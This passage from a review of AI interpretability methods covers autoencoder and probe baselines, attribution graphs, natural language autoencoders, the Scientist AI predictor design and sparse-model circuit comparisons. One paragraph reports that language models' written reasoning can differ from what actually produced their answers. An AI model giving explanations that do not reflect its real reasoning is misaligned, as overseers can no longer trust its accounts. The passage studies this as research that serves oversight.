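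Researchers need controls to test whether an autoencoder's features are the variables the model uses, because interesting examples are not enough to show this. Guide Labs' technical report cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that compared trained autoencoders with random baselines. The baselines did as well as the trained autoencoders at predicting properties of the text from a few features, and at changing the model's behaviour by editing features. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder learned anything meaningful.

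Probes have a similar problem. The report cites studies in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings. An investigator who finds a concept in a trained model should therefore check how easily the same method finds it in a randomised one.

Korznikov and colleagues found that features also vary between training runs. Guide Labs sells an alternative to these methods, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out their faults, but Nelson and colleagues found the same instability while trying to improve sparse autoencoders.

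Describing how features work together is harder still. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections. Attribution graphs, a newer method, produce simpler circuits for commercial language models, but they don't fully explain what determines the models' attention. They also give clean results only for one prompt at a time, so an auditor can't use those results to predict what the model will do with the next prompt.

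Extraction also requires annotation, but at a later stage, when someone has to name the features and test the names. Barbiero and colleagues point out that each new version of a model may have entirely different features, so this work starts again with every release.

### Explanations in sentences

An explanation written in sentences needs no separate step to name its parts. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 with the same 0-to-1 score they used for Steerling-8B. The scores were consistently above 0.8, so the factors influencing the answer were largely unrelated to those influencing the explanation. The score measures responses to very small changes, and a larger change might affect both.

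Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, instead describe a model's activations in text. As with any autoencoder, a natural test is whether a second network can rebuild the activations from the description. Success would show that the text carries the information, but not that the words have their usual meaning, because two networks trained together can develop a private code, like the "handshake" that Camburu and colleagues found in a review classifier.

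Another useful test is therefore to change a statement in the description, rebuild the activations from the new text, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the statement implies. Barbiero and colleagues group natural language autoencoders with methods that do not enforce agreement with human concepts or make the output depend on those concepts. This classification follows from the autoencoders' design and does not measure how accurate their descriptions are.

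### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which a predictor would use statements in ordinary language to reach its answers. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. A person could ask for the reasons behind each step of an explanation, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

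*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design mathematically. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the bridge is safe" in a newspaper becomes "this newspaper claimed that the bridge is safe". The Predictor can answer directly or use an Explainer, which proposes other relevant statements. In that case, the Predictor estimates the probabilities of those statements and averages over them.

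Suppose the question is whether a bridge will need repairs this year, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the cables are corroded". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It estimates the chance of repairs at 0.8 if the cables are corroded and 0.1 if they aren't. The answer is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

The system can return the statement about the cables with its answer as an explanation. A person could verify several parts of it:

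- **The arithmetic.** Anyone with the three probabilities can recalculate the answer.
- **The statement.** An engineer can inspect the cables. If the statement is a step in a mathematical proof, software may be able to check it.
- **The probabilities.** If the Predictor is well calibrated, about 30% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should turn out to be true. Checking this takes many statements with known outcomes and says little about any one of them.

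The explanation doesn't show why the Predictor gave 0.3, because a neural network produces that number. As in a concept bottleneck, only the last step is readable. The Explainer might also omit something more important than the cables, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission. A reader also can't assume that the network uses "corroded" the way an engineer would. Bengio and colleagues say that the broader pattern of evidence, not the wording alone, has to anchor the intended meaning of such statements.

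Scientist AI has so far been supported by arguments, not experimental results. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan without equations. The 2026 paper proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare such Predictors are. That theorem concerns harm, so it would not verify an explanation even if its assumptions held. The paper also specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it.

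### Comparisons on the same task

Few experiments compare the two routes directly. Barbiero and colleagues trained four concept-based language models and an ordinary one on the same stories, but did not extract concepts from the ordinary model to see whether those would have been as useful. Leemann and colleagues applied extraction methods to representations already trained for disentanglement, and their results are more relevant to combining the routes than to choosing between them.

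The comparison by Gao and colleagues comes closest. They used the same method to search for circuits in sparse and ordinary models with the same overall prediction error, on the same tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller, which is strong evidence that training can make later extraction easier. But the experiment didn't test how accurately people could use the circuits to predict or correct the models. It also matched the models by performance rather than computing power, and an ordinary model given as much computing power as the sparse one would have been far more capable.

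Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training aimed to make combinations of layers from both models give the same answers as the original.

The researchers then edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This sharply increased the ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on a task about colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Because the sparse model is a surrogate, a proof about its circuits would apply to the ordinary model only if the difference between the two models were bounded.
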